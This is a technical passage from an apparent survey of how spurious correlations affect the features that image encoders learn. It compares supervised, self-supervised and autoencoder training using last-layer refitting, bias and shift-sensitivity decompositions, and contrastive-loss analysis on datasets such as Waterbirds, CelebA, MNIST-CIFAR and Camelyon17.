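The second baseline is the untrained encoder discussed earlier, which has the same design but random weights. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word-level representations through an untrained encoder. A linear classifier then tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% using ELMo's second layer. With a small neural network as the classifier, the untrained encoder scored 97.1% and ELMo's second layer scored 97.0%. This baseline was partly trained, because its inputs came from the trained ELMo model.

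Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, cited by Hewitt and Liang, found that trained encoders clearly outperformed untrained ones once they reduced the number of labelled examples. Description length can also reveal such a difference. Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with a version that had random weights above the word level. Accuracy was 97.8% for the trained version and 95.7% for the random one, but the online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

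The remaining baseline is a classifier trained on inputs that contain only the core feature, such as centred grey digits with the same flipped labels. The theoretical ceiling for the coloured digits is 75%, but a classifier with only 100 noisy labels probably can't reach it, even when trained on clean shapes. The baseline gives a more realistic target for each sample size. A classifier trained on a good encoder's output may still exceed it, because the encoder may represent shape in a form that is easier to learn from than pixels.

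The following invented scores show how the comparisons work together.

| Input to the classifier | 100 labelled images | 5,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 68% | 74% |
| Raw pixels | 56% | 73% |
| Untrained encoder | 58% | 72% |
| Digit shape alone | 70% | 75% |

With 100 images, the trained encoder is 10 points better than the untrained encoder and 12 points better than raw pixels, so training made the digit much easier to learn. With 5,000 images, it is only one point better than the pixels, and a researcher who tested only at that size might conclude that training achieved almost nothing. One untrained encoder may happen to preserve shape better than another, so the researcher should repeat the test with several sets of random weights before relying on a gap between the trained and untrained encoders.

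## Separating the classifier's error from the representation's error

A drop in accuracy on shifted data can come from the encoder or from the classifier. For the Waterbirds networks described earlier, refitting the last layer showed that much of the drop came from the classifier. Shi and colleagues turned this idea into a routine measurement. They fit two linear heads on the same frozen encoder, one using original data and the other using shifted data, and compared the results. An early version of the study appeared in a 2022 workshop paper, *How Robust Are Pre-Trained Models to Distribution Shift?*, and the full study was presented at ICLR in 2023.

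### Two heads on one encoder

The encoder f trains only on the original data. Let cᵢ be the head fitted to original images and cₒ the head fitted to shifted images. The method needs three accuracies, all on held-out images:

- accᵢ(f, cᵢ), the original head on original data
- accₒ(f, cᵢ), the original head on shifted data
- accₒ(f, cₒ), the new head on shifted data

If the shifted data are decorrelated, the last of these is the score in Wang and Jordan's test.

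The total drop in accuracy that a user would notice is accᵢ(f, cᵢ) − accₒ(f, cᵢ). Adding and subtracting accₒ(f, cₒ) splits it into two parts:

accᵢ(f, cᵢ) − accₒ(f, cᵢ) = [accₒ(f, cₒ) − accₒ(f, cᵢ)] + [accᵢ(f, cᵢ) − accₒ(f, cₒ)] = b + s

The drop in accuracy has two parts. The linear head bias, b, is the accuracy that a new head recovers, and the shift sensitivity, s, is the drop that remains with the new head.

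In the table's coloured-digit example, colour matches the digit in 90% of the original images and half of the shifted ones, and a quarter of the labels are flipped.

| What the representation records | Original head, original data | Original head, shifted data | New head, shifted data | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| Digit and colour, but the original head uses colour | 70% | 50% | 75% | 25 | −5 |
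| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The total drop is 20 points in each of the first two rows. In the first row, no head can do better because the encoder didn't record the digit. In the second, a new head recovers all 20 points, and s is negative because the new head uses a better feature than the original head did.

In general, the combinations mean the following.

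| | Low s | High s |
|---|---|---|
| Low b | The encoder and the original head both cope with the shift, or the encoder was never much use | The new head can't find the information either, or the shifted images are harder |
| High b | The encoder kept the information and the original head misused it | The new head recovers only part of the drop |

The last row of the digit table shows that an encoder that records nothing gets a perfect score on both b and s, so these scores are not enough without the accuracies.

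### Two synthetic datasets

Shi and colleagues compared eight ways of training an encoder. Three are self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) that train the encoder to match altered views of the same image. Four are autoencoders: a plain one, a variational autoencoder (VAE), and two VAE variants, β-VAE and IWAE. The eighth is ordinary supervised training. Of their six datasets, two are synthetic, two are collections of real images, and two are versions of those real collections with an added correlation.

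The first synthetic dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, contains the joined digits and photographs described earlier, with fixed pairs in the original data and random pairs in the shifted data. In the results below, the task is to classify the photograph. The first two columns are calculated from the published figures by adding s to the new head's accuracy or subtracting b from it.

| Encoder | Original head, original data | Original head, shifted data | New head, shifted data | b | s |
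|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, average | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoders, average | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% | 0.8 | 47.6 |

With the original head, the self-supervised encoders score 51.3% and the supervised encoder 50.7%, where random guessing would give 50%. The new heads show that the self-supervised encoders and the autoencoders had recorded the photograph, but their original heads used the easier digit. A researcher who used only the original heads would wrongly conclude that none of the encoders had recorded the photograph.

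MNIST-CIFAR is a clean test of this because the shift changes only how digits and photographs are paired, so the new head has no unfamiliar kinds of digits or photographs to adapt to.

CdSprites, the other synthetic dataset, contains ovals, hearts and squares in different colours. Each shape has its own colour in the original data, but shape and colour are independent in the shifted data. With new heads, the self-supervised encoders averaged 82.7% accuracy at classifying shape, the autoencoders 52.5% and the supervised encoder 44.0%. Subtracting b (49.3, 19.1 and 10.7 points) gives accuracies of 33.4%, 33.4% and 33.3% with the original heads. This is chance accuracy for three shapes, so the usual test again didn't distinguish the encoders.

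Methods of the same type differed widely, which the averages don't show. BYOL reached 91.1% on the shapes and SimSiam only 69.2%. Among the autoencoders, IWAE reached 58.9% and the plain autoencoder 46.1%.

Shi and colleagues also trained encoders on versions of CdSprites in which colour and shape were less strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.75 or lower, new heads on both the supervised and the self-supervised encoders classified shape perfectly, so the supervised encoder seems to fail only when the correlation is nearly perfect. The autoencoders' accuracy stayed near 50% however strong the correlation was, probably because they don't store shape in a form that a linear head can use. Colour can't have displaced the shape in their case, since weakening the correlation made no difference.

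### Tissue scans and satellite images

Camelyon17 contains patches of tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer. The shifted patches come from a hospital that supplied none of the original ones. FMoW contains satellite images from different continents, and the task is to name the type of site shown, such as an airport or a wind farm. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that FMoW combines a shift between regions with a shift over time. The FMoW figures below are worst-group accuracies, where the groups are regions.

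| Encoder | Camelyon17, new head | b | s | FMoW, new head | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, average | 89.8% | 8.8 | 1.6 | 29.6% | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Autoencoders, average | 86.9% | 31.7 | −0.2 | 22.8% | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Supervised | 86.8% | 7.4 | 3.5 | 35.6% | 6.9 | 37.7 |

On Camelyon17, the self-supervised encoders were three points better than the supervised one, a small difference given a spread of one or two points between training runs. On FMoW, the supervised encoder was best by six points. Labels evidently helped the encoder learn what distinguishes one type of site from another. Shi and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders did badly because they used much of their capacity on fine visual detail.

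Real datasets rarely have a correlation as strong as the one in MNIST-CIFAR, so the researchers added one by selecting images. They did not change the shifted data. In the strongest version of Camelyon17, all benign patches come from the first two hospitals and all malignant ones from the third. In the strongest version of FMoW, each region supplies only certain types of site, for example ports and wind farms from Asia, and dams and airports from Africa. The table gives the accuracy of new heads.

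| Encoder | Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | Camelyon17, correlation 1 | FMoW, correlation 0.5 | FMoW, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, average | 85.7% | 80.9% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Autoencoders, average | 86.3% | 83.1% | 20.5% | 18.3% |
| Supervised | 81.5% | 73.4% | 32.3% | 25.7% |

On FMoW, the supervised encoder is ahead of the self-supervised average at a correlation of 0.5 and falls behind only at 1, by just 1.2 points. On Camelyon17, the gap is 7.5 points. The paper's text gives these gaps as 2% and 10%, which doesn't match its tables. The Camelyon17 result is also noisy, since the supervised encoder's accuracy has a spread of about six points across ten runs.

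So training without labels has a large advantage when a simple spurious attribute predicts the label perfectly, as in the two synthetic datasets, but little or none on real images with weaker correlations. An encoder trained this way may still be the only option when there are no labels, but these results don't show that it is generally more robust.

### Problems with b and s

A low b can mean that the original head already used the relevant information, or that the encoder captured almost none of it. The supervised encoder on MNIST-CIFAR shows the first case when the task is to name the digit (b is −0.3 and the new head is 97.7% accurate) and the second when the task is to classify the photograph (b is 0.8 and the new head is 51.5% accurate). On FMoW, b is about seven points for all three kinds of encoder, although their accuracies with new heads range from 22.8% to 35.6%.

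A low s can simply mean that the encoder was poor to begin with. On FMoW, the autoencoders have the lowest s and also the lowest accuracy. For the supervised encoder, s falls from 37.7 on the ordinary FMoW data to 25.1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 12.3 at a correlation of 1. It falls because, over the same range, accuracy drops more on the original data (from 73.3% to 38.0%) than on the shifted data (from 35.6% to 25.7%), so the lower s doesn't show that the encoder became less sensitive as the shift became more extreme.

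Shi and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to the selection of images, which lowers accuracy on the original data. A smaller training set can't be the whole reason, because they made all the selected versions the same size and this accuracy still fell from 57.4% at a correlation of 0.5 to 38.0% at 1. At full correlation, all the images of a given type of site come from one region, so the encoder may have had too few examples of the types found in regions with few images.

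The autoencoders on CdSprites have the reverse problem. Their s rises with the correlation, although the accuracy of new heads on shifted data stays near 50%. The increase must come from the original data, where colour becomes a better predictor of shape. A high s here reflects how much colour helped before the shift, and doesn't necessarily mean that the representation of shape got worse.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already warned that accuracy on the original data can confound comparisons of robustness. In their example, one model drops from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data but loses almost three times as much. They therefore compare each model's shifted accuracy with what its original accuracy would lead one to expect:

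effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on original and shifted data, and β is a curve fitted to many ordinary models. The curve almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

Shi and colleagues use the name "effective robustness" for the total drop, b + s, and describe it as the original measure with its sign reversed. But the total drop omits β, so the two are different quantities. A model can have a large drop and still do better than other models with the same original accuracy. To correct s for original accuracy, a researcher would need many encoders to estimate the normal new-head accuracy at each level of original accuracy. Even this wouldn't be enough alone because, as Taori and colleagues point out, a training method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both kinds of data.

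When worst-group accuracy is used on FMoW, the original head and the new one may have different worst regions, so b and s may be differences between accuracies in two separate regions.

### Adapting to new images

On Camelyon17, the new head learns from a tenth of the shifted patches and is tested on the rest. Both parts come from the same hospital, so the new head can learn how that hospital's scans look as well as how to ignore misleading clues. Its gain over the original head combines the two effects. Shi and colleagues also don't report keeping each patient's patches in one part. If a patient's patches are in both, the new head has an easier task than it would with new patients.

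Their figures suggest that adaptation accounts for much of b here. If b mainly reflected the original head's use of the added correlation, it should rise with that correlation. Instead, when the correlation rose from 0.5 to 1, the average b fell from 20.7 to 18.0 for the autoencoders and from 7.9 to 4.1 for the self-supervised encoders. The original heads on these encoders lost about one point or less. However, b for the plain autoencoder rose from 19.0 to 35.1, and a stronger correlation can also lower b by damaging the representation. Still, b was already 31.7 for the autoencoders on the ordinary Camelyon17 data, which had no added correlation.

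A third head would separate the two effects. Let c_d be a head fitted to decorrelated images from the original hospitals, so that each hospital supplies the same proportion of malignant patches. Then

b = [accₒ(f, c_d) − accₒ(f, cᵢ)] + [accₒ(f, cₒ) − accₒ(f, c_d)]

The first bracket is the gain from removing the correlation, and the second is the further gain from learning on the new hospital's scans. The heads should be trained on equal numbers of images, because a difference in sample size would also affect the result.

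*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows how much the number of shifted images can matter. In its experiment, a network trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs of household objects was tested on art. Accuracy was 62.9% without refitting, 68.0% with the last layer refitted on 20% of the art images, and 74.7% with it refitted on 80%. The same encoder would therefore have a b of 5.1 or 11.8, depending only on how many images the researcher used to refit the last layer.

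With few images, b can be negative. On Camelyon17 with full correlation, the new head on the BYOL encoder was 2.2 points worse than the original head, but the spread was four points, so this could be chance.

FMoW's shifted data are also not decorrelated, because nobody balanced the types of site across regions. A new head may be able to use the region as a clue to the type of site, so the independence argument doesn't apply, and a score above chance doesn't prove that the encoder recorded the site itself.

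In both real collections, Camelyon17 and FMoW, the researchers also chose training settings and stopping points by accuracy on a shifted validation set. The earlier warning about tuning on the test groups therefore applies to both the supervised and unsupervised encoders in this comparison. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* instead uses only original validation data, on the grounds that a user seldom knows what shift to expect.

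### Comparing with a fully retrained network

Much of the trouble with s comes from subtracting accuracies on two different datasets, one of which may just be harder. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, avoided this by making all their comparisons on the shifted data. They measured how well three classifiers did there:

1. The best existing method, without access to the shifted data.
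2. A frozen encoder from ordinary supervised training, with a new linear head fitted to images from both the original and the shifted data.
3. A whole network trained on both.

The difference between the first two shows how much a better head could gain. The difference between the last two shows how much the frozen encoder is missing, because the third network could adapt its features as well as its head.

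The new head was about 10 to 15 points better than the best existing methods and usually did about as well as the fully trained network, though it was about five points behind on a few datasets. When Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted new heads to the encoder as it was before supervised training on the original data, the results were not reliably good, so the features that mattered came from that training. They conclude that the main obstacle is usually finding a robust classifier, and that the features may already be good enough. They add that features can be sufficient for this purpose without corresponding to anything meaningful in the image.

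Suppose a network trained entirely on shifted FMoW data reached 40% in the worst region. The supervised encoder, which reaches 35.6% with a new head, would then fall only 4.4 points short, and most of its s of 37.7 would reflect the difficulty of the shifted images. If the network reached 70%, the encoder would fall 34.4 points short. Because s would be 37.7 in both cases, this comparison is needed to tell them apart.

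The conclusion about supervised features seems at odds with MNIST-CIFAR, where the supervised encoder kept almost no information about the photograph that its new head could use. The results probably differ because Rosenfeld and colleagues trained on several sources at once, and no single simple attribute predicted the label perfectly in all of them. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that when ordinary training learns some useful features poorly, later steps can do little to compensate, so the features limit performance. The supervised encoder in MNIST-CIFAR seems to have this problem.

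### Which layer counts as the encoder

A network computes a representation at each layer, and researchers usually test the last one before the head. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear heads to the earlier layers as well. They used frozen, publicly available networks and nine datasets, and trained the heads on either original or shifted data, as in the two-head protocol.

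On a coloured version of MNIST, a new head on the best earlier layer of a ResNet was 16.8 points more accurate than one on the last layer. On CIFAR-10 with added noise, the gain was 6.3 points. For vision transformers, the differences were much smaller, from −0.2 to 1.3 points. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer by its accuracy on shifted validation images, which helps the earlier layers a little because there are several to choose from. This advantage could hardly account for 16.8 points. The results were also similar when they used nonlinear classifiers or allowed for the different sizes of the layers.

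Heads fitted to original data also did better on earlier layers than on the last, by about 20 points on CelebA. These earlier-layer heads often did nearly as well as a last-layer head refitted on shifted data. The values of b and s therefore depend on which layer is used, and a high s at the last layer doesn't show that the whole network lost the information.

The choice of layer could matter for the comparison on MNIST-CIFAR. Supervised training encourages the last layers to keep what predicts the label and compress the rest, so an earlier layer of the supervised encoder might contain information about the photograph that the last layer lacks. That information would still be unavailable to a user who fits a head on the last layer, but the claim that supervised training never learns the photograph would be wrong.

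### The disagreement about contrastive learning

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that contrastive encoders can represent an easy feature well and suppress harder ones. Shi and colleagues write that they found the opposite, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study not fitting its heads to shifted data.

This explanation is doubtful, because the earlier study had no correlation for a head to exploit. One of its datasets, Trifeature, combines ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Each of the 1,000 combinations appears 100 times, and the researchers split the images at random into 90% for training and 10% for validation. Colour therefore doesn't predict shape, so the heads were already learning from decorrelated data. A head refitted on a fresh decorrelated sample should score about the same, which would make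 b close to zero. In the other dataset, the researchers pasted copies of a randomly chosen digit onto each photograph, so the digit doesn't predict the object either.

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 contrastive encoders on Trifeature and seven on the photographs with digits, varying the training settings. Encoders with a lower training loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and on digits but more errors on shape, texture and objects. The harder features had become less accessible to a linear head, and head bias can't explain that change.

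The two studies also address different questions, so both could be right. Shi and colleagues test whether unsupervised encoders keep more than supervised ones when a spurious attribute predicts the label. Robinson and colleagues test whether contrastive encoders keep every feature, and how the settings affect this. Even in the more favourable study, SimSiam encoded colour perfectly on CdSprites, but a linear head on its representation identified only 69.2% of the shapes. In Tian and colleagues' moving-digits experiment, described at the start, a contrastive encoder also dropped a feature, even though that feature was independent of the others.

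The results still partly conflict. On CdSprites, shape was perfectly readable from self-supervised encoders when its correlation with colour was weak, but on Trifeature some contrastive encoders did poorly on shape even with no correlation. CdSprites has three shapes and no textures, while Trifeature has ten of each. Shi and colleagues searched for good training settings, whereas the earlier study deliberately included settings that favoured one feature over another. Both groups left out colour changes when making views for these datasets, so that doesn't explain the difference. Varying the number of shapes, the textures and the training settings one at a time could show which matters.

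Robinson and colleagues also define suppression more strictly than they measure it. By their definition, an encoder suppresses shape if Z has the same distribution for every shape, so no classifier could recover shape from Z. Their linear heads can only show that shape is hard to recover linearly. A nonlinear classifier might still recover it, as in the earlier example with the product of colour and digit.

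### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Shi and colleagues' comparison since 2025. The closest study, by Uselis and Oh, examines the layers of trained classifiers and doesn't repeat the comparison between kinds of training.

Other work gives mixed support. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) concludes that spurious correlations in self-supervised training can make it harder for an encoder to learn core features, and that resampling the training data, a standard remedy, is not effective. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also treats these correlations as a weakness of self-supervised methods. Both papers are consistent with the MNIST-CIFAR results, because a self-supervised encoder can lose part of a core feature and still keep more of it than a supervised encoder does.

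*Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that self-supervised encoders for microscope images were substantially more robust to domain shift than supervised ones. It classified each image by its nearest neighbour in the representation. This avoids fitting a linear head, but a nearest neighbour can still match on a spurious attribute. The self-supervised encoders were also trained on more data, because supervised training could use only labelled images, and this may explain part of their advantage. On a protein localization task, one of the self-supervised encoders did worse than the supervised baselines.

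*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) found the opposite ranking with a different kind of shift. As noise and other corruption in CIFAR-10 images increased, SimCLR's accuracy fell much faster than that of supervised training with the same image alterations. Such noise makes the object harder to see without adding a misleading clue to the label, so an encoder that keeps more of its input has less of an advantage and may keep more of the noise.

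## How the encoder's training changes the result

An encoder tends to represent a feature if doing so lowers the training loss and if the feature emerges early enough in training. A spurious attribute hinders the core feature on both counts, because it already provides part of the same reduction in loss. The size of this effect depends on the training objective, the strength of the correlation and the encoder's earlier training. Encoders trained with labels are a useful comparison because researchers have tested many of them with heads fitted on decorrelated data.

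### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, the method that Izmailov and colleagues used on Waterbirds. It refits a network's last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. To make the result more stable, they fit ten heads on different balanced samples and average the weights. A penalty sets many of the weights to zero. They train their encoders with labels, unlike Wang and Jordan, but they also train the head on decorrelated data.

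The table gives worst-group accuracies. The task in CivilComments is to spot toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Original head | Refitted head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

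The refitted heads perform about as well as group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training. The ordinary networks had therefore learned much of the core feature, but their original heads gave it too little weight.

The original head is also far more sensitive to training settings than the encoder. Across eight settings on Waterbirds, the original head's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while the refitted head's stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%. Comparing these networks by their original heads would therefore show large differences that have little to do with the representations.

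Kirichenko and colleagues also computed the network's score for each bird on plain grey, for each background alone and for the complete picture. The score for the complete picture was close to the sum of the other two. If the last layer mostly adds separate contributions from bird and background, a new head only needs to shrink the background's contribution.

The result depends on whether the encoder has already seen the images used to fit the new head. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% when the researchers used held-out balanced images, but 80.7% when they used balanced images from the encoder's own training set. They then trained an encoder without any images from the rare groups and fitted its head on balanced training images, including rare ones the encoder had not seen, and accuracy rose to 89.0%. The ordinary encoder had probably memorised some of its rare images, which made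 them poor examples for the head. Wang and Jordan's test should likewise use labelled images that the encoder has never seen.

### The strength of the correlation

How much of the core feature the encoder retains depends on how closely the spurious attribute follows the label. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this with coloured digits grouped into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), each with its own colour. They trained a small network from random weights, then fitted new heads on digits with random colours. They added no label noise, so the highest achievable accuracy is close to 100%, and guessing gives 20%.

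| Training images with the matching colour | Original head, worst group | Refitted head, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. At a 95% match, the encoder had lost only about three points, although its original head had lost more than 50. Most of the damage to the representation came as the match rose from 95% to 99.5%. In a set of 50,000 images, 2,500 would break the pairing at a 95% match but only 250 at 99.5%.

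Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar threshold in a more controlled setting, using strings of +1s and −1s as inputs. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten numbers in the string and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Products of more numbers are harder for a network to learn, so the researchers could set each feature's difficulty and, separately, how often the two features agree.

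Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature. Stronger correlation between the two features made little difference up to a point, after which the delay grew sharply. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance. Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the two features and that refitting the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights from the spurious group, which fits the additive scores on Waterbirds.

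The 77.3% accuracy when colour matched the class perfectly is harder to interpret. Colour alone identified the class, so learning shape would have done little to lower the training loss, and even random weights can preserve some shape information. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't report results for an untrained network on the coloured digits, but they ran a related check on Dominoes. They trained an encoder only on the upper half of each image, a handwritten 0 or 1, and then fitted a head to classify the lower half. The head was still 92.5% accurate at telling 7s from 9s, 92.1% at telling coats from dresses, and 61.4% at telling cars from trucks.

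Encoders trained on both halves beat these baselines on all three tasks when the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images. At 100%, they were clearly better only on the 7s and 9s, where they scored 99%. Their high score for coats and dresses at 100% is therefore no evidence that training captured the clothing, though without the baseline it could easily be mistaken for that. The result for cars and trucks agrees with Shi and colleagues' supervised encoder, which kept almost nothing usable about the photograph when a digit predicted the label perfectly.

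### Pretraining and architecture

The encoder's earlier training can matter more than its training on the correlated data. The table lists worst-group accuracies Kirichenko and colleagues measured with heads fitted on balanced data.

| Encoder's training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

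On Waterbirds, an encoder that never trained on the dataset scores within about four points of the best result, while one trained only on Waterbirds performs close to chance. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, the encoder trained only on the dataset does better than the one that never trained on it.

Izmailov and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMoW and the chest X-rays. ConvNext, a large convolutional network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, scored 94% on the worst Waterbirds group before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. Many of the bird species are classes in that version of ImageNet. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning, especially for encoders with large-scale pretraining.

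On every dataset except the X-rays, a model's worst-group accuracy with a refitted head rose roughly linearly with its ordinary accuracy, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Specialised training such as group DRO added at most a percentage point or two once the head was refitted. This suggests that a better general-purpose encoder usually helps more than a special objective. However, raising ordinary accuracy may not help if the network does it by relying more on the spurious attribute.

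Some training settings affected only the head. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads and the highest with new ones. Other settings damaged the representation. FMoW encoders trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, had 30% worst-group accuracy after the head was refitted, compared with 42% for encoders trained on unaltered images. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes detailed satellite images too hard to learn from.

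Erasing a random block of each picture also hurt performance on Waterbirds. This may be because the bird is small, so the block can cover it completely while leaving much of the background visible. The network then has to rely on the background for that picture. The same problem is worse when an encoder trains without labels and has only the altered pictures to learn from.

### When the core feature is the noisier one

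Refitting succeeds on these benchmarks partly because of their labels. Ye and colleagues argue that training with labels preserves the core feature well only if that feature predicts the label with less noise than the spurious feature does.

In their simplified model, introduced earlier, the label's own error has variance v₁ and the spurious feature's noise has variance v₂. If the encoder stores only the mixture that best predicts the label on correlated data, a new head that restores the core feature to full size also amplifies the spurious noise. On shifted data, its mean squared error is

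v₁ + v₁² / v₂ = v₁ (1 + v₁ / v₂)

The lowest possible error is v₁, the core noise. If v₁ is a quarter of the spurious noise v₂, the head's error is 25% higher than this minimum. If v₁ is four times v₂, its error is five times the minimum, although a smaller multiplier can reduce it somewhat.

Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor, 1 + v₁/v₂, is an upper limit for a two-layer linear network after long training if v₁ is smaller than v₂. If v₁ is larger, they prove that the error stays above the best possible by a margin that can grow with v₁/v₂, however long training lasts. Real networks are not linear and usually have room to store the features separately, so the problem could easily be smaller in practice than the theorems imply.

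Experiments suggest that the encoder's training does affect the result. Ye and colleagues used a version of Dominoes in which the photograph is the core feature and the digit is spurious, with 25 combinations of noise. They started from an ImageNet encoder and compared heads fitted on decorrelated data before and after training the encoder with labels. Training improved accuracy by as much as 6.7 points when the digit was noisier, but lowered it by as much as 12 points when the photograph was noisier.

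On Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the label in 5% of training images. Training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were correct, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of them were flipped. Training was already harmful with 6% flipped. On CelebA, flipping labels only reduced the gain from 2.5 points to 0.5.

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose Freeze then Train. It computes some of the numbers in Z with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It freezes these numbers, then trains the rest with labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with heads fitted on decorrelated data.

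| Training labels flipped | All of Z trained with labels | Half and half | All of Z from principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The last column barely changes because the encoder is never trained on the flipped labels. This is a clear advantage of training without labels, but a qualified one here, because the components come from an ImageNet encoder, which was trained on a different kind of label.

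The original coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues violate the condition by design, because colour predicts the label better than shape does. In Wang and Jordan's version, colour is the weaker predictor, so an encoder trained with labels would be less likely to mix it into Z.

Refitting also has limits when the labels are accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture by fitting a new head on pictures with their original textures replaced by an image-processing program. When shape and texture indicated different objects, the share of the network's choices that matched the shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a whole network trained on the altered pictures. Some of the gap may come from shape information that a linear head could not get from the frozen encoder.

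### What a contrastive loss rewards

Contrastive training uses no labels. The encoder lowers its loss by representing any feature that helps pick an image's true partner out of the candidates.

Suppose there are N candidates, and the encoder records one feature perfectly and nothing else. If a share pₖ of the images have the value k, the true partner ties with about Npₖ candidates, so the loss is about log(Npₖ). Averaged over the images, this is

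L ≈ log N − H, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

H is the entropy of the feature, a measure of how many different values it takes and how evenly. With 256 candidates and logarithms to base 2, an encoder that records nothing has a loss of 8 bits. Recording one of two equally common colours lowers it to 7. If the digit is independent of the colour, recording it as well lowers the loss to 6. If the two are correlated, the digit adds less:

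| Images whose colour matches the digit | Further reduction from recording the digit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

The benefit of recording the digit therefore shrinks as the correlation grows. At 99% it is still positive, but so small that an encoder with limited capacity or training time may never learn to record the digit.

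An encoder may also gain little from learning a second feature even when the two features are uncorrelated. If every picture has its own distinctive background and both views show it, the background alone identifies the true partner. The loss is then close to zero, so encoding the digit can barely reduce it. This fits Tian and colleagues' explanation of why their encoder dropped the moving digit. Adding more candidates increases the benefit of encoding another feature only if some candidates match the true partner on the first one.

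Tissue scans probably have the same problem. Two crops of one patch share a stain and a scanner, which often identify the hospital. With 16 equally represented hospitals, recording the hospital would lower the loss by 4 bits even if the encoder learned nothing about the cells. Altering the crops' colours would reduce this incentive but hurt performance on tasks where the stain matters.

The calculation shows which features the loss rewards, but the encoder may not learn them in training. Robinson and colleagues' encoders often captured shape less well as their loss fell, even though shape was independent of colour. The formula also applies only to methods that compare candidates, such as SimCLR. SimSiam and BYOL only match the two views of an image, and they prevent the encoder from giving every image the same output in other ways.

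### Spurious connectivity

The altered views can also favour a spurious attribute by linking pictures that have different labels. *Views Can Be Deceiving* calls this spurious connectivity. It can arise on Waterbirds as follows:

1. A random crop cuts most of a duck out of a picture and leaves the lake.
2. The objective pulls the crop's representation towards that of another view, in which the duck is visible.
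3. A crop from a picture of a sparrow over a lake also shows mainly water, so it gets nearly the same representation.
4. Training therefore pulls the duck and the sparrow together through the water that their crops have in common.

A crop that showed only the bird could also link two ducks in different places. Which link is stronger depends on what the alterations tend to destroy.

The theory behind this treats the images as a network in which each link has a weight, the probability that two views come from the same original. Let w₀ be the weight for views that agree on both label and attribute, w_A for those that agree only on the attribute, w_Y for those that agree only on the label, and w₁ for those that agree on neither. For a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse, and with equally large groups, the best representation separates the two attribute values by an amount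 proportional to

√( w₀ + w_A − w_Y − w₁ )

and the two labels by an amount proportional to

√( w₀ + w_Y − w_A − w₁ )

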